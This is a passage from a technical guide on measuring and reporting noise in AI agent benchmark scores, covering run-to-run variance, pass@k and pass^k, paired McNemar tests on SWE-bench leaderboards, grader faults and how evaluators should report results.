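
| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
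| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The study's abstract mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points, but six of the 12 are below that. Each figure is also a rough estimate, since an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7.

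Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation for any model and scaffold, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's pass rate by 11 and 15 points. An evaluator who sets it for repeatability may test a weaker agent. Temperature 0 mainly made runs diverge later. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and passed.

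The study graded each attempt once, so it doesn't separate reward noise from agent variation. Grading probably contributed little to the variation in scores. If the tests were as stable as in the re-grading of the Darwin Gödel Machine archive, they added less than 0.1 points to the standard deviation. Slow commands and lost connections during the attempts could have added more, and they can't be detected from the scores alone.

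### Variation that remains after a reset

An agent's score can vary widely between attempts at the same task, even when the environment is restored before each one. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 business applications, gave partial credit for each completed checkpoint, and restored the applications to the same state before every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts at one personnel task, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on an expense claim.

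These examples vary more than typical tasks do. The standard deviation of the benchmark score is therefore probably below 3.4 points, which is what it would be if all 106 tasks varied as much as the personnel task. The three leading models scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%, too close to rank them on one run each.

A reset doesn't control what happens afterwards, so starting every attempt from the same state doesn't rule out the environment as a cause of the swings, although Shi and colleagues argue that it does. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes desktop tasks in which screenshots taken after two clean resets, a minute apart, differed. Clocks, notifications and cursor animations change the image, and loading delays can change the result of a click. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks received a zero in at least one of three attempts and a positive score in another.

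Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026) removed most of the randomness from the model itself to see how much variation was left. They ran three small models on the desktop benchmark OSWorld at temperature 0, using inference whose output doesn't depend on batch size. If every run had been identical, the share of tasks passed in all three attempts would have equaled the average pass rate.

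| Model | Average pass rate, normal sampling | Passed all three | Average pass rate, deterministic | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |

With deterministic inference, the gap between the two figures narrowed only from 10.1 to 7.9 points for OpenCUA and from 10.1 to 8.5 for UI-TARS-1.5, and it grew from 10.7 to 12.7 for Qwen. Unless some randomness remained in the inference, much of the variation on these tasks must start with small differences in the environment. Re-judging would attribute that variation to the agent.

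Larger models can be sensitive to such differences too. When two of the three attempts used a desktop with cosmetic changes, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not statistically significant, and Kimi's result hardly changed.

Getting the same result from repeated evaluations on stored screenshots doesn't show that complete attempts are repeatable. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) retrained a computer-use agent many times and found that nearly all the variation came from training. Evaluating the same trained model again gave the same result every time. But that evaluation measured how often the model chose the right action on stored screenshots, so no page had to load and no connection could fail.

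The complete attempts ran on website replicas with frozen clocks and identical starting states, but a fault still affected the scores. When the server reloaded the model before every attempt, one test produced five successes out of five and an identical test produced none. If the attempts were independent and the true success rate was 50%, a split that extreme, in either order, would occur about 0.2% of the time. A more likely explanation is that all the attempts in a test shared an error. The scores became stable after the server was changed to load the model only once.

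### From unstable tasks to a standard deviation

Suppose an agent passes each task with some probability *p*, which differs between tasks, and that all attempts are independent. For a fixed set of *N* tasks and *m* runs, the variance of the average score is

mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*Nm*).

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails contribute nothing to the variance between runs. For example, if an agent always passes 220 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, never passes 120, and passes each of the other 160 half the time, its true score is 60%. The mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 160 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.08, so the score from a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.08/500), or 1.26 points. Averaging five runs reduces this to 0.57 points.

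An evaluator can estimate the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) from a few runs. With two runs, the estimate is half the share of tasks on which they disagree, as with repeated gradings. With three runs, it is a third of the share of tasks with mixed results. If a positive score counts as a pass, the figures from *GUI-HARVEST* give an estimate of 0.039 to 0.068. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.6 points.

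Comparing this prediction with the actual spread of whole-run scores is a useful check. If the standard deviation predicted from the tasks is 1.26 points but the scores of ten runs have a standard deviation of 3, the attempts are probably not independent, and something is affecting many tasks in the same run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

With one run per agent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent that is truly 2 points better will score lower than its rival about 17% of the time. More runs reduce that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% significance level, with the tasks held fixed, each agent needs about

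15.7 *s*² / *d*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation of one run. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 2, the result is 8.8, or nine runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives these numbers of runs per agent for the smallest, middle and largest standard deviations it measured:

| True difference | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
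| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A stricter test also requires more runs. For example, detecting a difference of 2 points at the 1% level with *s* = 1.5 takes 14 runs.

The formula assumes the evaluator already knows *s*. An evaluator who has to estimate *s* from the same runs needs a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. Nine runs per agent then detect the 2-point difference only about 76% of the time, and reaching 80% takes ten. One run per agent can't provide an estimate of *s*, so the table's one-run entry is usable only with a value of *s* from earlier tests.

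Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, borrowed *s* in this way. They ran each of eight baselines three times, applied the resulting noise estimate to modified agents that they had run only once, and set a stricter threshold for those single runs. This assumes that the modification doesn't change the noise, which they checked with repeated runs in nine modified settings. The noise did not clearly increase in eight of them, and for the ninth they used the larger value.

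The method saves money, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. Suppose the three baseline scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If that value were exact, a single run of a modified agent would have to beat the baseline average by 2.9 points to be significant in a one-sided 5% test. Because it is estimated from only three runs, the correct threshold is 5.1 points. Pooling the variances of several baselines gives a more reliable estimate if the baselines are similarly noisy.

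### More tasks or more runs

The calculations so far concern the agent's score on one fixed set of tasks. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks adds error, just as the choice of seeds does in a simulator. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

*B*/*N* + *W*/(*Nm*),

where *B* is the variance of the pass probabilities between tasks and *W* is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*). More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In the 500-task example, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.08. With a budget of 500 attempts, the standard errors are:

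| Design | For tasks of this kind in general | For the chosen tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |

It is therefore usually best to run every available task once before repeating any. After that, more runs help compare agents on this particular benchmark, but they help less in supporting claims about tasks beyond it. Even with unlimited runs of the 500 tasks, an estimate of performance on tasks in general would have a standard error of 1.8 points. Any extra tasks also need sound tests.

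A common shortcut treats all attempts as independent. Mustahsan and colleagues use it for their confidence intervals, calculating the standard error as √(score × (1 − score) / number of attempts). For five runs of the example benchmark, this gives 0.98 points. The correct standard error is 0.57 points for these tasks and 1.9 points for tasks in general.

### Spreading runs over several days

Suppose that the independent error of a run has a standard deviation of 1.26 points, as in the 500-task example, and that the error shared by all runs on one day has one of 1.0. With *D* days and *r* runs on each, the variance of the average is

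1.0²/*D* + 1.26²/(*Dr*).

| Schedule | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run | 1.61 points |
| Five runs on one day | 1.15 points |
| Twenty runs on one day | 1.04 points |
| One run on each of five days | 0.72 points |
| Two runs on each of five days | 0.60 points |

Five runs on separate days give a more precise score than 20 runs on one day. The evaluator should also vary the time of day. If the runs are spread over months, however, drift can change the score they are meant to measure.

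As on live websites, running two agents on the same days cancels the error they share. With five runs each, one a day, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.80 points if they run on the same five days and 1.02 if they run on different days. The standard error is 1.62 if each agent does all five runs on a single day and the two days differ. At one run a day, detecting a 2-point difference takes seven days if the agents share them, but 11 days per agent if they don't. Sharing days doesn't cancel the error from a problem that affects only one agent, such as an overloaded model provider.

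To estimate the shared error, the evaluator needs at least two runs on each of several days. The evaluator can then estimate the variance between days by dividing the within-day variance of a single run by *r*, the number of runs per day, and subtracting the result from the variance of the daily averages. In the example with two runs a day, the daily averages would have a variance of about 1.79, of which 0.79 is independent error. A few days give only a rough estimate, so spreading runs across days is safer than trusting a result that shows no day effect.

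### pass@k and pass^k

Two agents with the same average score can differ in consistency. One might always pass the same 60% of tasks, while the other passes each task 60% of the time. Pass@k and pass^k distinguish them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed, both averaged over tasks. For *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

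If an agent passed a task *c* times in *m* attempts, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes, or C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*). With seven successes in ten attempts, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%. Raising the observed 70% success rate to the fifth power would give 16.8%, but that method overstates pass^k on average. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of sets of *k* that contain only failures.

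In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym was less consistent, with a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-5, running in their Agent S3 software, passed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but about 36% in all ten.

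Reward noise can produce the same pattern in an agent that never varies. Suppose an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, and that the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct attempts at random:

| *k* | Measured pass@k | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 35.9% |

Without grading errors, every figure would be 60%. The measured pass^k keeps falling as *k* grows because one false fail in *k* attempts makes the whole task count as failed. False passes inflate pass@k instead. If the grader wrongly passed 1% of failed attempts, the tasks this agent never solves would add 3.8 points to pass@10.

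The effect on pass^10 also depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. If the same 5% average came from a tenth of the solvable tasks, whose tests wrongly failed half of all correct attempts, pass^10 would be 54.0% instead of 35.9%. An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's consistency should therefore check the grader first, and grade each attempt on unstable tasks several times.

Unclear instructions can also lower pass^k. An agent may interpret a vague request differently on each attempt, while the grader accepts only one interpretation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state the success criteria, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Its average pass rate also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%, so the clearer wording made tasks easier as well as more repeatable.

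### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation beside the score. In the symbols used above, it is

*B* / (*B* + *W*),

the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if every task gives the same result every time and 0 if all tasks have the same pass probability. They call values of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and lower values poor. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population and the repeated attempts as independent.

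They made 64 runs of each question in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools. On its hardest level, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 with search scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.629. They interpret the higher correlation as greater consistency and suggest trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation improves too.

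That rule is unsafe because the correlation also depends on the score and the mix of tasks. For pass-or-fail results, *B* + *W* equals score × (1 − score), which gives *W* ≈ 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.091 for GPT-5. Two runs of GPT-4o would disagree on about 9% of the questions, and two runs of GPT-5 on about 18%. Although GPT-5 is a much better agent here, GPT-4o's results change less from run to run, mainly because it nearly always fails.

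In an extreme case, where an agent passes every task 98% of the time, two runs agree on 96% of the tasks, but their correlation is 0 because the tasks are all equally difficult for the agent. Reward noise also affects the correlation. For the perfectly consistent agent in the previous example, the false fails alone would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.88.

The correlation is still useful for planning. The variance of one run on a fixed set of *N* tasks is

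(1 − correlation) × score × (1 − score) / *N*.

For a score of 60%, a correlation of 0.67 and 500 tasks, this again gives a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. An evaluator who finds a published correlation for a similar agent on the same benchmark can use it to choose the number of runs before paying for a pilot.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Checking the results after every run and stopping once the difference is significant makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. With an ordinary 5% test, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. An evaluator who wants to stop early needs a stopping rule, chosen before the first run, that accounts for the repeated checks.

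*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses such a rule, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to check whether a change has made an agent worse. Suppose the agent should pass at least 90% of attempts, and the evaluator wants to catch a fall to 80%. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an agent that still passes 90% and a 10% chance of accepting one that has fallen to 80%.

The test keeps a running total. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, so one failure offsets about six passes. The evaluator accepts the agent if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, rejects it if the total rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and otherwise runs another attempt. An agent that never fails is accepted after 20 attempts, and one that fails every attempt is rejected after five.

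Bhardwaj compares this with a test of fixed size, which needs about 109 attempts. The sequential test would need 52 on average if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. The 34 appears to be a mistake, since the paper's formulas give about 54 attempts in both cases, or about half as many as the fixed-size test. Bhardwaj also reports 78% fewer attempts in experiments with three types of agent task, which is possible when the agents are far from the boundary. The reduction is smaller near the boundary. At a true rate of about 85%, the sequential test needs roughly 80 attempts on average and sometimes far more than 109.

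The evaluator should therefore set a maximum number of runs in advance and allow for an inconclusive result. Bhardwaj uses a similar three-way verdict for tests of fixed size. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and more evidence is needed. With a threshold of 85%, an observed rate of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and just passes after 200.

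The guarantees hold only if the attempts are independent and have the same probability of success. Running the easy tasks first makes that probability change over time, so the evaluator should draw tasks in random order. An error shared by several attempts makes them dependent. The five straight failures caused by Sahu and Pandey's reloading server would have been enough for this test to reject the agent within a single session. Requiring attempts from at least three or four days before any verdict reduces the saving, but it prevents problems on a single day from deciding the result.

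## Comparing agents and reporting the result

A leaderboard usually ranks agents by a single score. If the agents attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can learn more by comparing them task by task. This needs no extra runs, and it often shows that two neighboring agents are too close to rank.

### Counting the tasks on which two agents differ

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once. Both pass 350 tasks, both fail 89, A alone passes 35 and B alone passes 26, so A scores 77.0% and B scores 75.2%. Only the 61 tasks with different verdicts help to show which agent is better.

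If the agents were equally good, each of those 61 tasks would be as likely to favor A as B. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 61 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 26. If *n* tasks differ and the less successful agent wins *c* of them, the probability is

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *c*)] / 2^*n*.

| A alone passes | B alone passes | Gap | *p* |
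|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 26 | 9 tasks (1.8 points) | 0.31 |
| 38 | 23 | 15 tasks (3.0 points) | 0.07 |
| 39 | 22 | 17 tasks (3.4 points) | 0.04 |

If the agents differ on 61 tasks, the gap must reach 17 tasks to be significant at the 5% level. The required gap is smaller when the agents agree more often. If they differ on only 20 tasks, a split of 15 to 5 is enough, which is a gap of 10 tasks, or 2.0 points.

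Testing both agents on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise for the same reason that using the same random seeds does. As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents, so their results are usually correlated. In the example, each score has a standard error of 1.9 points and the correlation is 0.67, so the difference has a standard error of 1.6 points. An evaluator who had only the two totals couldn't account for the correlation and would get a standard error of 2.7 points, so the agents would have to be 5.3 points apart for the difference to be significant.

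When the agents attempt each task several times, the evaluator averages each agent's results on each task, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, and calculates the standard error from the 500 differences. Entering every attempt in the McNemar test as a separate task would make the result look too certain.

### Errors that a paired test misses

The statistical test allows for luck that affects each task independently, such as variation in the model's wording or a grading test that fails at random. It also treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger pool. With one run per agent, it can't show how much each of these sources contributed to the variation.

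The test doesn't account for an error that affects one agent on many tasks. Suppose A alone passes 39 tasks and B alone passes 22, so *p* is 0.04. If B timed out on eight of those 39 tasks because its model service was overloaded, and would otherwise have passed them, the split without the overload would have been 31 to 22, with a *p* of 0.27. A memory limit that stops only one agent has the same effect, and it will recur in every run. The evaluator has to prevent such errors by running both agents on the same days and machines, or find them in the logs.

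### An audit of the SWE-bench leaderboards

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied the McNemar test to neighboring entries on four SWE-bench leaderboards. They used the published verdicts on each task for 254 submissions, as of 30 July 2026, and ran no models themselves.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Spread of the tested scores | Neighboring pairs | Pairs the test could separate |
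|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, top thirty | 500 | 8.8 points | 29 | 0 |
| Lite, top thirty | 299 | 21.1 points | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 18.3 points | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 52.4 points | 23 | 14 |

The method separated no neighboring agents on Verified, largely because their scores were so close. The top thirty agents passed between 352 and 396 tasks, so the average gap between neighbors was 1.5 tasks. Neighbors typically had different results on 61 tasks, as in the example above, and would have needed a gap of about 17 for the method to separate them. At most two of the 29 gaps could have been that large. The Test leaderboard has more tasks and a median gap of 42, so the same method separated most pairs there.

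Comparing every pair of agents in the Verified top thirty is more informative. The test found a significant difference in 194 of these 435 pairs, but 435 tests at the 5% level would produce about 22 false alarms even if all the agents were equal. The Holm correction sets stricter thresholds to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, and 41 pairs still differed significantly under it. The leaderboard therefore distinguishes some of its top thirty agents, but only those that are far apart.

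The top agents are hard to tell apart because they mostly solve the same tasks. The top ten all passed the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that can distinguish them. Removing the uninformative tasks doesn't help. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some of the top twenty passed and others failed, the spread of scores grew to 18.7 points, but the test still couldn't distinguish any agent from the one ranked next to it.

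Adding tasks does help, but it can take a great many. If the agents keep differing at the same rate, the benchmark must grow by a factor of about

1.96² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²,

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks that only one agent passed. For the split of 35 to 26, the factor is 2.9, or about 1,450 tasks. Even then, the chance of a significant result is only about half, and an 80% chance takes about 2,950 tasks. Among the leading neighbors on Verified that were not exactly tied, the typical factor was 52, or about 26,000 tasks.

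These data can't show how much of this uncertainty, if any, comes from reward noise. The audit treats every published verdict as correct and has only one run per submission, so it can't separate the effects of task choice, agent variation and grading errors. The re-grading of the Darwin Gödel Machine archive suggests that the grader contributes only a small share of the uncertainty on this benchmark.

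### How often rankings change when agents run again

Noise can reverse the order of two agents that are a few points apart, but it rarely reverses agents that are far apart. If both scores have the same standard deviation and their errors are independent, the chance that the truly better agent scores lower in a single run is:

| True difference | SD of 0.5 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 3 points |
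|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 32% | 41% |
| 2 points | 0.2% | 17% | 32% |
| 5 points | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 10 points | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.9% |

*Accelerate Bench* tested this by running eight agents three times on every task. These are the scores in percent:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 29.7 |
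| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

The agents in first, second and last place were the same in every round. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash swapped places, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models and GLM-5.2 changed order among themselves. Of the 28 pairs among the eight agents, four changed order at least once, and these were the only four with mean scores less than 3 points apart. Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones) was between 0.79 and 0.86 for any two rounds, which means that two or three pairs were reversed. These changes include agent variation, so reward noise alone would have a smaller effect.

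Ranks in the middle of a crowded leaderboard are less stable than ranks at the top. In *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026), 102 teams submitted agents that plan simulated astronomical surveys, and each team's score came from three runs on each of four tasks. The organizers estimated the uncertainty in the ranks by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly drew new sets of three from the recorded runs and ranked the teams again, 2,000 times in all. The 90% intervals spanned at most two places for teams in the top ten, while the median width was 20 places for teams ranked 31st to 60th.

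The typical standard error of a team's score was 149 points, while neighboring teams were typically 92 points apart. Only 18 of the 101 neighboring pairs differed by more than chance would easily explain. The intervals are probably too narrow, because drawing from only three runs understates their spread by about 18%. They also apply only to the four task versions the hackathon used.

*Business Arena* (2026) ran 15 models ten times each in a simulated market. To check its ranking, it divided each model's runs at random into two groups of five and ranked the models separately in each group. After 50,000 such splits, it concluded that the ranking reflects lasting differences between the models. Any evaluator with several runs per agent can do this check without running the agents again.

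Rerunning only the grader gives similar results. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), four language models each judged chatbot answers ten times. Many verdicts changed between runs, but each judge ranked the same model first all ten times. Kendall's τ between two leaderboards from the same judge averaged 0.90 to 0.98, but was 0.69 for the least consistent pair. Those judges graded single answers rather than agents' work, and software tests are usually more consistent than language-model judges.

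### When the grader changes the order of distant agents

A fault or change in the grader can reverse larger differences between agents than random noise can. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Yangze Liu, 2026) reports such a fault on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes full records of its runs. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two kinds of agent software, a general-purpose agent and a simpler one written for the benchmark. The general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that use the database.

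τ-bench calculates a reward only when a conversation formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited without triggering that ending, and HAL then recorded a failure. The grader had run on only 51% of its attempts, compared with 98% for the other agent. When Liu graded the missing attempts, the general-purpose agent's average rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Of the 351 pairwise orders among the 27 archived runs, 48 reversed.

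Part of the 13-point gain is spurious, because some of these tasks require no change to the database, and τ-bench passes them even if the agent did nothing. On the tasks that do require a change, the score rose by only 5 points, from 28% to 33%. More runs or a paired test would have made the 13-point gap look more certain without correcting the fault. HAL's maintainers reproduced the fault and added a warning to the leaderboard, but had not changed the published scores as of 3 November 2026.

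Deliberate corrections to a benchmark also change rankings. When the maintainers of τ²-bench fixed the grading of its banking tasks and regraded 17 submissions, 4 of 136 pairs changed order and gemini-3-flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers announced the change and published both sets of scores. An earlier release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without warning that scores were no longer comparable. The new criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 stored conversations and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. Comparing scores from before and after such a change can therefore mislead by more than most run-to-run noise would.

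### Standard errors when results come in groups

For conclusions about tasks in general, treating repeated attempts at one task as independent makes the standard error too small. The same happens with related tasks, such as those from one software project. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlation within each group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

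Here *n* is the number of results, *s̄* is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results in the same group. If two results in a group are usually both above or both below average, the products of their deviations are usually positive and the standard error grows. In the planning example with five runs of 100 tasks, clustering by task gives a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 2.2 if all 500 attempts count as independent.

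The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a group are. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that among the top ten models on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to tell apart with 80% power. Clustering by subject raised this to six.

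An evaluator clusters by task to draw conclusions about new tasks from the same projects. Clustering by project is safer for conclusions about other projects, but the estimate is rough if the benchmark has only a dozen projects. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from a table of results per task.

### Rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval gives the range of places an agent could hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build it from paired tests of one agent against all the others, with a Holm correction. If *M* agents compete and first place is the best, then

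- the agent's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of agents that are significantly better
- its worst possible rank is *M* minus the number of agents that are significantly worse.

If agent X is one of ten agents, and one of the others is significantly better and four are significantly worse, the interval for X's rank runs from second to sixth. Each interval is valid for one agent chosen in advance, but that doesn't guarantee that all the intervals on a leaderboard are right at once.

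Neuhof and Benjamini also tested bootstrap intervals. In simulations where some models were truly tied, these contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on paired tests. Bootstrapping is therefore risky in the crowded middle of a leaderboard, where ties are most likely.

Tiers are easier to read but depend on an arbitrary rule. Liu and colleagues started at the top of the Verified list and put each agent in the current tier unless it was significantly worse than that tier's leader. This gave tiers of 8, 12 and 10 agents. With the Holm correction, the same 30 agents formed two tiers of 19 and 11.

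A boundary between tiers doesn't always mark a real difference. In the three-tier version, the last agent in the top tier passed 382 tasks and the first in the next tier passed 378, a difference too small for the test to detect. Agents in the same tier may also differ. In the example at the start of this section, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.3 to +4.9 points, so A could be nearly 5 points better. Rank intervals avoid sharp boundaries, so they are a better choice when readers can work with a range.

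### Noise floors from repeated baselines

A noise floor is the smallest difference that an evaluator can distinguish from the ordinary variation of one agent. To measure it, the evaluator runs a baseline agent several times under the conditions of the real test. If the baseline's *m* runs have a standard deviation of *s*, a single run of a new agent must differ from the baseline's average by

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*)

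to be significant. The factor *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in *s*. For *s* = 1.5 points and a two-sided 5% test, the thresholds are:

| Baseline runs | Required difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 points |
| 5 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 3.2 points |

This puts most of the cost on one agent, which can be cheap. *AgentLens* used a mid-range model for its five repeated runs because it completes many tasks but is inconsistent enough to show variation. The standard deviation was 0.94 points, so two single runs of similarly noisy agents would need to be about 3.7 points apart. A model that passes nearly everything may vary less, and one with a slow or faulty host may vary more. Hu and colleagues therefore matched each modified agent to a baseline with the same model and software.

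A noise floor measured in one afternoon will be too low, because it leaves out differences between days. The SWE-bench audit gives a rough idea of longer-term variation. In five cases, a team submitted the same named combination of model and software more than once, and the number of tasks passed differed by 13 to 116, with a median of 27 (5.4 percentage points). The software had probably changed between some of these submissions, so these differences are an upper estimate of the noise.

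### What a report should state

A reader can judge a score only with enough detail about how the evaluator produced it. A report should state

- the number of runs of each agent, their dates, and whether the agents ran on the same days
- the versions of the model, agent software, container images, tests and grader
- the limits on memory, processors, time and tokens
- the share of each agent's attempts that ended in an infrastructure error, and the share that reached the grader
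- the tasks left out, and why
- the rule for retries and for attempts without a verdict, with the number of each
- the average of all runs, an interval around it, and the kinds of error the interval covers.

Liu recommends reporting the share of attempts that reached the grader because it would have exposed the HAL fault immediately. Readers would have been suspicious of a 30% score if they had seen that only 51% of attempts were graded. Evaluators should also publish the verdict on every task, since others need those verdicts to run a paired test.

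Changes to a live website can be recorded even though the site has no version number. The AgentLab software from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues can repeat an old run's actions on the same tasks and display what differs from the original run. Their leaderboard shows the range of reproduced scores beside the original score.

For agents that learn from one task to the next, the retry rule must also specify when to rerun a failed task. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested web agents that store lessons from earlier tasks. If the browser crashes during task 12, the agent starts task 13 without whatever it would have learned. Rerunning task 12 at the end would correct its verdict but leave the later ones affected. The researchers reran such tasks before the agent continued.

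### One result reported badly and well

Here is an invented result as a developer might announce it:

> Agent A passes 77.8% of the benchmark, ahead of agent B at 75.1%.

The 77.8% is the best of A's five runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five is on average 1.2 points above the true score. B's figure comes from one run three months earlier, with an older version of the tests. A better report would read:

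> Agents A and B each attempted 496 of the benchmark's 500 tasks five times, once a day from 3 to 7 August 2026. The other four tasks were excluded because their reference solutions failed in screening. A passed 76.6% on average and B passed 75.2%. The difference is 1.4 points (95% interval −0.4 to +3.2), so these runs don't show which agent is better. The interval covers the choice of tasks and independent variation between runs, but not wrong tests or a fault that affected one agent on all five days. Both agents used release 2.1 of the tests and images, with four processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a 60-minute limit per task. Infrastructure errors ended 10 of A's 2,480 attempts and 15 of B's. Each was replaced by one new attempt, which counted whatever its result, and every attempt in the final count reached the grader. Regrading one run per agent changed 3 of 992 verdicts.

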